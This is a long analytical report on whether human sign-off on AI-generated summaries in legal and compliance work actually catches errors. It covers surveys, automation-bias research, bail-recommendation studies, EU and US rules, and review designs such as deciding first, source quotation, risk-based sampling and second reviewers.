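White & Case asked the 168 respondents whose organisations used AI why they used it. The most common reason was saving time (73 percent), followed by saving money (71 percent), freeing compliance staff for other activities (64 percent) and regulators' guidance (48 percent). Only 21 percent said they were following their peers. White & Case interprets these answers as a sign of growing pressure to "do more with less", since risks and data are growing faster than staff and budgets. One compliance employee at a US company said that changing regulations had made manual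 work so slow that AI became "inevitable".

The figure for regulators' guidance suggests that governance pressure can itself push a department towards AI, though some respondents may only have meant that the guidance reassured them. US prosecutors, for example, ask whether a company's compliance staff have enough access to data to test and monitor its controls in good time, and a company may decide it needs software to use that data. The wish to save money is less specific to governance, since family-owned companies want to save money too.

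Managers add to the pressure. *Compliance officers grapple with AI risks as upper management pushes adoption* (Gonzalez, 2026) described this pressure on compliance officers in June, and most respondents to Compliance Week's April survey said that executives or the board were driving AI projects. In February, the accounting firm EY (2026) polled 500 leaders at large US technology companies. They estimated that 52 percent of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight, and 78 percent said adoption was outpacing their organisation's ability to manage the risks. Asked to choose between two options, 85 percent said their organisation put speed to market first and managed regulatory and ethical risks along the way. The other option was "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment", so many respondents who favour moderate vetting probably chose speed.

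A later EY survey is closer to the question, because its 202 respondents were senior decision-makers at US listed companies worth more than $1 billion. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98 percent had a formal AI governance policy, but 26 percent could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47 percent knew that their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. EY advises companies on AI governance, so it benefits from findings that they need more of it.

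These polls show that companies under heavy governance pressure often put speed first, but they are weaker evidence that this pressure reduces checking than they seem. A company that bypasses its own governance to meet a deadline is giving in to commercial pressure, and more governance pressure might have prevented the bypass. The polls also lack a group of private companies to compare with the 202 listed ones.

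The polls also concern the launch of AI tools, while the argument depends on each reviewer having more output to check, which can easily happen. The supervisor at the pump maker has two hours a week to approve thirty supplier checks, or four minutes for each. If AI lets the analysts finish sixty files a week and the supervisor's hours stay the same, each file gets two minutes, but finding the false sentence about the customs investigation takes about five minutes, even for someone who knows which article to open.

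However, a faster tool need not increase the supervisor's load, because the number of supplier checks depends mainly on how many suppliers the company deals with. The department could keep the load at thirty files and have the analysts spend the saved time on checking. The "other activities" in White & Case's survey may include this extra checking. The load rises if the company uses the saved time to cut staff or to check suppliers it used to ignore. The pressure to adopt AI is well documented, but a heavier load for each reviewer is only plausible, because none of these surveys counted files per reviewer.

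### Why a recorded sign-off favours quick reviews

Suppose the pump maker's board orders that a named person must review every AI summary, and the legal department builds a log to prove that the reviews happened. A supervisor can compare the summary with the file, which costs $60 in time and catches 70 percent of serious errors, or approve it after a glance, which costs $1 and catches almost none, and the log entry is the same either way.

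If managers look only at the log and the turnaround time, the glance is better for the supervisor in every respect. Credit for caught errors could change this, but it would have to be large. If 2 percent of summaries contain serious errors, the careful check catches one error in about 71 files, so each caught error would have to be worth about $4,200 to the supervisor to cover the extra $59 per file. A careful supervisor also builds up a visible backlog, while the errors that a hasty one approves may never be discovered.

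American mortgage lenders provide an extreme example of reduced checking that did not involve AI. Before a lender could take a borrower's home, many courts required a sworn statement from someone who knew the facts, so that somebody would check them. In 2010 the public learned that employees had for years signed such statements in bulk without reading the files. One employee of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute. In 2012 five large lenders agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion.

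Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues more broadly against relying on such rules. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use, for example by forbidding fully automated decisions or requiring that a person can overrule the algorithm. Green found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they often follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Second, the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can shift responsibility to that person.

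Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for a decision, the agency would have to justify that use and show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way it proposes. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Under the same rule, the pump maker's legal department would have to show that supervisors catch errors before the board could count the supervisors' approvals as a safeguard.

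The first flaw applies more to some legal tasks than to others. Many of the algorithms Green discusses predict what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, and an official cannot look up the answer. A supplier's risk rating is more like these predictions than a citation is, because a lawyer can look up the citation.

Spatola (2026), a social psychologist, makes a similar criticism of efficiency targets in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Spatola argues that when an agency introduces AI to save time, its staff learn that questioning the output has more drawbacks than benefits for them, and review becomes "procedural theater". The article is an opinion piece about public agencies and has no data on how often this happens.

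Directors may not know what to ask for instead of a log. Hodge (2026), in *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*, reports PwC's finding that directors do not understand how AI works or creates value. A director who does not know that a fluent summary can be false has little reason to ask how many errors reviewers catch, and "100 percent reviewed" sounds reassuring. Policies are also easier to produce than controls. Gonzalez (2026), in *Inside the Mind of the CCO survey*, reports that most compliance teams allow AI use but that governance lags behind.

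Professional duties and pride in their work also give lawyers and compliance staff reasons to check, though no log captures these reasons. A company can also design a better record, such as one that holds reviewers accountable for how they checked each important claim. Where only the sign-off counts, reviewers have an incentive to approve at a glance, and the mortgage case shows that people doing legal paperwork respond to it. The number of legal and compliance departments that judge reviewers by sign-off alone is unknown because none of the surveys measured it.

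### A model of departing from a recommendation

A reviewer who rejects a tool's recommendation and turns out to be wrong may have more to explain than one who made the same mistake by following it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model the consequences of this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, an algorithm recommends either a safe or a risky action, and a person who also has information of their own makes the decision. The person shares the organisation's goals, except that they face an extra penalty for going against the recommendation, but only if they turn out to be wrong.

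For the pump maker, rejecting a supplier is the safe action and approving one is risky. Say that rejecting a sound supplier costs the company $1,000 and approving a bad one costs $9,000. The company wants the supervisor to reject a supplier if the chance that it is bad exceeds

1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000) = 10 percent

Now the tool recommends approval. If the supervisor rejects the supplier anyway and it turns out to be sound, the purchasing manager complains and the supervisor has to justify overruling a tool that the general counsel approved. If this trouble is worth another $1,000 to the supervisor, the threshold rises to

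(1,000 + 1,000) / (1,000 + 1,000 + 9,000) ≈ 18 percent

Suppose the supervisor reads the file and estimates a 15 percent chance that the supplier is bad. Approving the supplier has an expected cost of $1,350, and rejecting it costs the company only $850. But rejecting it costs the supervisor $1,700 once the extra trouble is included, so the supervisor approves it.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the extra penalty for departing from a recommendation and being wrong rises, people follow recommendations at least as often, and the organisation's expected loss stays the same or rises. The effect is greatest when people are unsure of the answer, because someone who is certain runs no risk by departing. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none because people stop using their own knowledge. An algorithm can reduce the damage by giving no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain,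 provided that people then face no extra penalty whichever way they decide.

The model may explain excessive caution better than missed problems. McLaughlin and Spiess expect the extra cost to be larger when someone makes a risky choice against cautious advice than when someone makes a safe choice against risky advice. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against a tool's advice may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit. For the same reason, a supervisor would be more afraid to approve a foundry the tool had flagged than to reject one it had cleared. The extra cost would then mostly make the company turn away good suppliers.

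The tool's approval can still encourage the supervisor to accept a false clearance, because it reduces the blame for a shared mistake. If "the tool cleared it" halves the supervisor's loss from approving a bad supplier, from $9,000 to $4,500, the threshold becomes 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,500), which is again 18 percent. Less blame also weakens the reason to open the file, because the supervisor has less to lose from an error that a check would have caught.

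### Judges in Kentucky

Bail decisions provide a real-world test of whether recommendations matter apart from the information in them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 criminal cases in Kentucky from March 2011 to June 2013. Court officers scored each defendant on a checklist of factors, such as earlier failures to appear in court, and converted the total into a rating of low, moderate or high risk. They described the case to a judge by telephone, and the judge decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

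In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The scoring did not change, and officers could already tell judges the risk level before the law, so the recommendation should have made little difference if judges used the tool only as information.

Before the law, 31 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. The recommendation raised this by 15 percentage points, or about half, compared with the trend among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, and this may explain part of the rise. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright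 finds that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, even though judges learned nothing new about them from a "low" rating.

Albright explains the change by arguing that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended the release. A case in Milwaukee fits this explanation. A district attorney there faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. But Albright did not measure blame or fear of it. The judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the law, or because overruling it took slightly more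 effort.

A software vendor's recommendation has much less authority than a state law, although a general counsel's approval of the tool may give it some. Legal reviewers are also usually deciding whether a statement is true, while the judges were deciding how much risk to accept. The house-valuation experiment by Aghazadeh and colleagues is consistent with Albright's result, at least for an algorithm of unknown accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested whether compliance staff follow approved tools to avoid blame.

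### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that a tool offers much protection. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the human operator closest to the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it. In one of her cases, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused more on their mistakes than on a design that had left them out of practice and then handed them control in an emergency.

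The court cases over invented citations fit Elish's argument, because trusting ChatGPT did not excuse the lawyers who relied on it. At the pump maker, the supervisor's name is on the approval of the foundry. An approved tool may offer more protection from blame inside the company than in court, because colleagues know who chose it.

If the supervisor expects to take all the blame either way, the tool no longer affects the decision and the threshold returns to 10 percent. If people blame the supervisor twice as heavily for an error made with AI, the threshold for approving a supplier falls to 1,000 / (1,000 + 18,000), or about 5 percent. That gives the supervisor a strong reason to check if there is time. With two minutes per file, the supervisor can only reject more suppliers, ask a colleague for a second signature or stop using the tool. None of these requires anyone to read the file, and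 rejecting more suppliers or stopping use of the tool may amount to under-reliance.

White & Case says that some legal and compliance teams distrust AI because they fear being held responsible for errors it introduces. This fear may be part of what respondents meant when they named over-reliance as a concern, but it does not show how much they check AI's work.

Following the tool gives reviewers cover, and missing its errors exposes them to blame. Both may affect how carefully they check, but at different times. Overruling the tool causes trouble this week, while a regulator might ask about a wrongly approved foundry in three years, if ever. People often give more weight to the more immediate consequence, so fear of blame should do more to encourage checking in court filings, where errors tend to surface sooner.

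### Do reviewers accept more errors?

People who follow a tool more often under pressure do not necessarily accept more of its errors. Albright shows that judges followed a recommendation more often, but not that their decisions became worse. Many judges still resisted it. Even after compliance rose 15 points from 31 percent, judges set harsher terms in about half of the cases where the law recommended leniency.

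Other research on bail also finds a good deal of resistance. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia concluded that risk assessment tools had little effect on incarceration and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. In a summary of research on judges, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects that many studies assume uncritical reliance without evidence.

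People may also be wrong to override an AI tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the overrides were no better than random. Pressure to follow the tool might have improved those judges' decisions.

Whether extra acceptance does harm therefore depends on which objections people give up. If 50 of 1,000 AI summaries are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 100 at random will reject about 5 of the wrong ones and accept 45. If pressure cuts the rejections to 20, that reviewer will accept about 49 wrong ones, which is only slightly worse. A skilled reviewer's 100 rejections might include 40 of the wrong summaries, so only 10 are accepted. If that reviewer drops four out of five objections, whatever their quality, the number of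 wrong summaries accepted rises to 42. The damage would probably be smaller in practice, because in McLaughlin and Spiess's model people first give up the objections they are least sure of.

Spatola offers more direct support for the claim that people accept more errors. In Spatola's own research, people relied more over time on AI that gave them direct answers than on AI that helped them think a question through. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to notice even obvious mistakes. The design of the assistance caused this. A department under pressure to save time would probably choose tools that give direct answers, but the research does not show that governance pressure caused anyone to miss an error. The conclusion of the four-premise argument is untested in legal and compliance work.

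### How governance can increase checking

Governance can also slow adoption. In a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, 96 percent of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026). A single affected project was enough to be counted, but a delay does give a department time to test a tool before hundreds of files depend on it. In EY's February poll, half of the technology leaders said the people in charge of AI governance or ethics could halt an important project on their own authority. Another 42 percent said a halt needed the board or the chief executive.

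A more recent survey by EY (2026) found senior leaders willing to accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to protect their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single vendor. By contrast, 85 percent of respondents to the February survey put speed first, although the two surveys asked different people different questions. None of the leaders' three aims in the EY survey is to check AI output more carefully, so the extra spending may not help the supervisor who has two minutes per file.

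Boards are paying more attention too. Cybersecurity Dive reports that EY found 48 percent of Fortune 100 companies disclosed AI as a focus of board oversight, up from 16 percent in EY's 2024 report. Disclosure takes little effort, but a board that has told investors it oversees AI has a reason to ask for evidence, which many companies may not have ready. Insurance Business' *Widening 'AI proof gap' exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* describes a survey of nearly 1,000 US business leaders in which 78 percent were not fully confident that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. As with Britain's new declaration, the effect on checking would depend on what evidence the auditor accepts.

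Companies might profit from overseeing their AI. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives and found that those whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34 percent more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65 percent more likely to report better cost savings. Successful companies can also afford more monitoring, so the figures do not show that monitoring caused the gains. Still, a compliance department can cite them when it asks for a budget.

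The best evidence against the four-premise argument comes from reviews that look for errors. Neely reports that among the listed companies in EY's survey that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review, 92 percent found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. Internal auditors, who test a company's controls independently of the departments that run them, can do the same for output already in use. Hodge (2026), in *Execs distrust AI outputs after internal audit flags errors*, reports PwC's finding that executives came to distrust AI output after internal auditors flagged errors in it. In these companies, governance produced information about how often the tool is wrong, which a sign-off log leaves out.

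That information can lead to better checking if it reaches the reviewers and they have time to act on it. It can also lead executives to reject good output if a few errors make them distrust everything. A thorough review that ends in approval also makes it easier for a supervisor to defend accepting "closed without charges" without opening the file, even though the assurance team tested the supplier tool on other suppliers' files.

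## What makes human review effective

Testing a tool before launch shows roughly how often it makes mistakes, but someone still has to catch the ones it makes afterwards. Reviewers can do that reliably only if they have the authority to reject the output, access to the sources behind it, the competence to judge it and enough time. The organisation also needs a record of what the reviewer examined, because otherwise it cannot tell a careful approval from a careless one.

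### How a sign-off can fail

If the summary falsely states that the customs investigation "closed without charges" and the supervisor at the pump maker approves the foundry, any of the five conditions could have been missing.

A supervisor may have doubts about a contract but no authority to act on them. If the purchasing department has already promised the order, and rejecting the contract requires the general counsel's consent but approving it does not, the contract will probably go ahead whatever the supervisor thinks.

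If the supervisor has seen only the summary, rereading it would not reveal the false sentence, because nothing else in the summary contradicts it. Attaching the file helps little if the supervisor cannot read the language of the key article and the only translation came from the same tool.

A supervisor who has the right article open still needs the competence to interpret it. The article reports that the authority opened an investigation in 2023, but a supervisor who doesn't know that customs cases can run for years might assume this one has ended and let the sentence stand. A competent supervisor may still lack time, since finding the article takes about five minutes and a busy week may leave two per file.

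A log entry with a name, a date and the word "approved" looks the same in all these cases. A useful record would show that the supervisor looked up the statement about the customs case, which article they read and what they concluded. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an organisation chart is similarly not enough to prove oversight, and a company needs a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

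These conditions make a good review possible but do not guarantee one. The teaching experts in the EduPanel experiment, for example, caught only 44 percent of the planted errors. An organisation therefore has to check both whether its reviewers have what they need and how many errors they catch.

### What the rules require

Most legal and professional rules cover the conditions of review but include little about its results. None of the rules below sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

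| Rules | Compliance work covered | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI used to monitor workers or decide about them, among other listed uses | Whether people can oversee the system and are suited to the task |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with serious effects on individuals | Whether a person really takes part in the decision |
| UK data protection law | Similar decisions about individuals | Whether human involvement is "meaningful" |
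| US Justice Department guidance | Any compliance programme that prosecutors examine | Whether the programme works in practice |
| US and New York bank supervisors' rules | Banks' risk models and screening software | Whether the bank tests the model or software |
| American Bar Association, Formal Opinion 512 | US lawyers' use of generative AI | Whether the lawyer checked enough for the tool and the task |

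### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets strict rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the act mentions by name.

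Organisations that use such a system also have duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. "Support" could include time and access to sources, but the article does not specify this. The logs record what the system did, and may not show what the reviewer read.

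Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to overcome it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the act puts too much responsibility for the bias on developers and neglects the system's design and the setting in which people use it. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. An experiment by Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), supports their doubts about awareness. People trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but overlooked just as many events that the automation had failed to report. At the pump maker, such training might help reviewers question "closed without charges" but not help them notice the bribery trial that the summary left out.

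The foundry check is outside these rules anyway, because the list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, has no entry for vetting supplier companies. The list includes AI that monitors workers' behaviour or helps decide on promotion and dismissal, so a tool that recommends discipline after a whistleblower's report would probably count. It also covers AI that helps judges research the law, but not AI that helps lawyers do so. The results can look odd. The European Commission's draft examples treat a law firm's tool for assigning work to associates according to their behaviour as high-risk, while a tool that writes the firm's court briefs has no entry on the list.

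Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect" on whether an AI system is classed as high-risk. One draft example is a tool that runs background checks on job applicants. Human review is formally part of the process, but recruiters may drop applicants the tool flags as "high risk" before anyone opens their file.

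These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. For most organisations, a system put into service before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A disciplinary tool that a company installs next year could therefore stay outside the rules as long as the vendor makes only small changes. The regulation also softened a general duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

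### Data protection law and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in. The right belongs to individuals, so it could protect a rejected bank customer or a dismissed employee, but not a foundry that loses a contract.

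Under guidance that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone give each decision token approval. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice looked at actual practice too. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on the score. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

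A vendor of risk scores for individuals therefore cannot assume that Article 22 concerns only its customers. The judgment also makes it harder to argue that a review is real just because the reviewer has the formal power to depart from the score. But frequent agreement alone doesn't show that a bank officer isn't really reviewing the scores, because a careful officer would also agree with accurate scores almost every time. To show real review, the bank would need records of what the officer examined, or evidence that the officer catches wrong scores.

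Article 22 could still change. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection law. They still have to negotiate the final text, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council draft appeared to drop the Commission's planned rewrite of Article 22.

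Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated analysis of someone's personal characteristics. The act allows more solely automated decisions than EU law does, provided that people can learn about the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British company therefore has less need to claim that a hurried human approval was meaningful, because it can often admit that the decision was automated and offer a proper review to anyone who objects.

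### Prosecutors, bank supervisors and the bar

Prosecutors using the US Justice Department's guidance on compliance programmes come closer to asking about results. They use it to decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. They consider whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Their questions about AI include how the company monitors whether its tools work as intended and what baseline of human decision-making it uses to assess them. The pump maker could answer the last question by comparing the error rate of AI summaries with that of summaries its analysts wrote by hand. The guidance covers supplier checks, hotlines and investigations, but it creates no duty to do any particular check, and prosecutors normally apply it only after they suspect a crime.

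Banks face questions earlier because supervisors inspect them routinely. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for "effective challenge" of banks' models by people with the competence to find flaws, the incentive to look for them and the influence to get them fixed. Incentive is easy to overlook, but without it a reviewer with authority and time may still have no reason to object. The agencies wrote the guidance for quantitative models, so it fits a risk score better than a written summary.

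FinTech Global's *The compliance gap that could expose your AI systems* describes a panel of compliance consultants hosted by ComplyAdvantage. The article lists an updated version of the guidance, SR 26-2, among the relevant rules and notes that US finance has no single standard for explaining AI decisions. The panel expected examiners to ask for audit trails, version histories and the names of those accountable. They also expected examiners to ask why a system did not flag a payment, which would reveal errors of omission. ComplyAdvantage sells compliance software, so it benefits if banks expect demanding examiners.

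New York State's financial regulator has a more specific rule, Part 504. The banks and money transmitters it covers must test their sanctions-screening software before and after they start using it, and the board or a senior officer must certify compliance every year. These tests check whether the software works, but not whether analysts clear its alerts correctly. EU anti-money-laundering law will address the human role from July 2027 by requiring "meaningful human intervention", but only in certain decisions about customers, such as whether to accept them, keep them or examine them more closely.

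The rule most relevant to the legal department is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. ABA opinions are advisory, but the rules each state enforces usually follow the ABA's model. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on generative AI without appropriate checking may breach the duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of documents and found them accurate.

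This is close to the process definition of over-reliance, and it makes evidence about the tool part of the standard. It doesn't specify how large the test must be or how soon a new version of the tool needs another test. Managing lawyers must also set policies and supervise the people who work for them, including non-lawyers. The opinion would therefore apply indirectly to a compliance analyst who reports to the general counsel, but it might not apply to one in a separate compliance department.

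### What compliance departments do

Compliance departments are much more likely to have a policy on AI than a way to check whether people follow it. Of the 117 compliance leaders who answered a question about safeguards in Ethisphere's 2026 survey, about 85 percent had a written policy on AI use, 69 percent expected a person to review AI-generated work before use, and 61 percent had training. Only 32 percent monitored or audited how staff used AI tools.

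In a later article on the survey, Ethisphere reported that only 15 percent required staff to document AI-assisted work and 21 percent required them to label it. If the same people answered the questions about review and documentation, at least 54 percent expected human review but didn't require documentation. Some of those teams may review carefully, but they would struggle to prove it. Only 11 percent felt "very prepared" to answer questions from a regulator, an auditor or the board about their use of AI.

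Probably no more than 32 percent of the organisations that answered test their reviewers, since "monitoring" could mean counting how often staff log in. Ethisphere's *Open letter new chief AI officer* gives lower figures, nearly 75 percent with a policy and 28 percent with monitoring, because it counts all 134 organisations, including those that skipped the question.

Banks seem aware of the problem. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance products, surveyed 230 US banking professionals, and 34 percent named automation bias as the greatest human-related risk to the safe use of AI. This figure measures concern and doesn't show how much people check AI output.

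### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or click to request it.

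Compared with showing the advice at once, these obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance as measured by outcome but did not eliminate it. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so a department could see little improvement among the staff who most need it.

Requiring reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the AI's can also make them reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Answering first may therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. It also doesn't guarantee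 that reviewers won't be misled, as shown by the pathologists who gave up correct estimates after seeing wrong ones.

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record an estimate before seeing the AI's output. The accountant would then see the output with links to its sources, verify it, and write down a conclusion with reasons. They have not tested the procedure on people, and they warn that a mistaken first estimate can anchor the accountant's later judgment and that compulsory checks can become "ceremonial".

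The main drawback of deciding before seeing the AI's answer is the time it takes. If the analyst had to write a full summary of the foundry's 140 pages before seeing the AI's version, the tool would save no time. Asking for an independent answer only where judgement matters is quicker. For example, the supervisor could look at the ownership chart and the newspaper articles, write down a risk rating and then see the tool's. Deciding first suits ratings better than facts, because a supervisor who wants to know whether a customs case has closed should look it up.

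### Checking claims against their sources

A source check works best when the tool makes it easy. The pump maker could require its tool to quote the passage behind every statement about a court case or an investigation. An ordinary program could then confirm that the quoted words appear in the file, and the supervisor would only have to judge whether they support the statement. The tool could not quote a real passage showing that the customs case had closed. It might instead quote the sentence about the investigation opening, but a supervisor who read that sentence would notice the mismatch.

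The evidence for this design is fairly good. Fok and Weld list five experiments in which explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI did better together than either did alone. However, a link to a page helps a reviewer less than a quotation does. Huang and colleagues tested two search methods on 18 figures from three banks' annual reports, which total 1,406 pages. Both methods ranked the intended page first for 13 of the figures and in the top three for all 18. But a reader on the right page still has to find the correct cell in the table and check the year and the unit.

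Checking each claim against its source takes little effort, but it cannot reveal the bribery trial that the summary left out. To look for omissions, a reviewer has to start from the file, for example by picking two of its newspaper articles at random and checking whether the summary includes anything important in them. A keyword search for words such as "trial" and "bribery" takes even less effort, though it will miss an article that uses other words.

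### Choosing which files to check

In an invented example, a pump maker's supervisor has about 100 hours a year to review 1,500 supplier checks, or four minutes each. In the same time, the supervisor could review 330 of them for 18 minutes each if the rest went through without a supervisor's review. The company could choose the 330 where an error would do the most harm.

| Supplier's risk | Files | Loss from a serious error | Files checked |
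|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | $60,000 | 150 |
| Medium | 450 | $8,000 | 150, chosen at random |
| Low | 900 | $1,000 | 30, chosen at random |

Suppose 2 percent of the files in each group contain a serious error, a four-minute check catches 20 percent of those errors and an 18-minute check catches 70 percent. Giving all 1,500 files the four-minute check would catch six errors a year and prevent a loss of $54,000. Giving the 330 files the 18-minute check would catch only four or five errors but prevent a loss of about $143,000. A manager who counted only errors caught or only sign-offs would choose the four-minute checks, even though they prevent less loss.

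Ethisphere recommends a similar approach for employees' disclosures of conflicts of interest. Companies would spot-check routine disclosures or leave them unreviewed, review those that need an exception before acting, and review those involving an investigation or a board member at every step. Ethisphere presents this as its opinion, not as a survey result, and has not tested it. Its partner Ethena sells an AI agent that sorts disclosures this way.

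The greatest danger is letting the AI determine how closely its own work is checked. If the summary omits the bribery trial, the tool may rate the foundry low-risk, which also makes the file less likely to be reviewed. The company should sort files by facts it knows before the tool reads anything, such as the country, the value of the contract and whether the supplier deals with customs officials on its behalf. The 30 random checks of low-risk files add only limited protection. If 2 percent of those files contain a serious error, a sample of 30 would include none of them more than half the time. Sampling also means that some errors will reach contracts unseen, which may be acceptable for cheap gaskets but not for allegations in whistleblower reports.

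### A second reviewer

The EU AI Act requires two people to verify a match separately when an organisation uses AI to identify someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a camera image, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second person adds less than the first, though. If each catches 70 percent of errors independently, the second catches 70 percent of the remaining 30 percent, or 21 percent of the total. With the second pump maker's figures, the extra check is worth about $55 per file but costs $60, so it would pay only for files where an error could cost more than about $14,300.

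However, reviewers are rarely fully independent. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment with crews, pairs were as likely as individuals to overlook events the automation had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. One reviewer may also rely on another, as LoDuca relied on Schwartz's research in the *Mata* case.

A company can make a second review more independent by hiding the first reviewer's verdict or by giving the two reviewers different tasks. One could check the summary's statements against the file, while the other reads parts of the file to look for omissions. In high-stakes cases, dividing the work this way is probably more useful than having both reviewers read the same summary.

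### A second AI as checker

A second AI can compare every sentence with the file for a few dollars, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Suppose 1,000 summaries contain 20 serious errors and human reviewers miss six of them. If a second AI flags 60 percent of all errors, independently of the reviewers, two or three will get past both. But if it shares the first AI's weaknesses or tends to miss the same subtle errors as the reviewers, it might flag only one of the six.

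AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same developer or with similar designs shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Buying a second AI tool from another vendor to check the first may help, but the two tools' errors still won't be independent.

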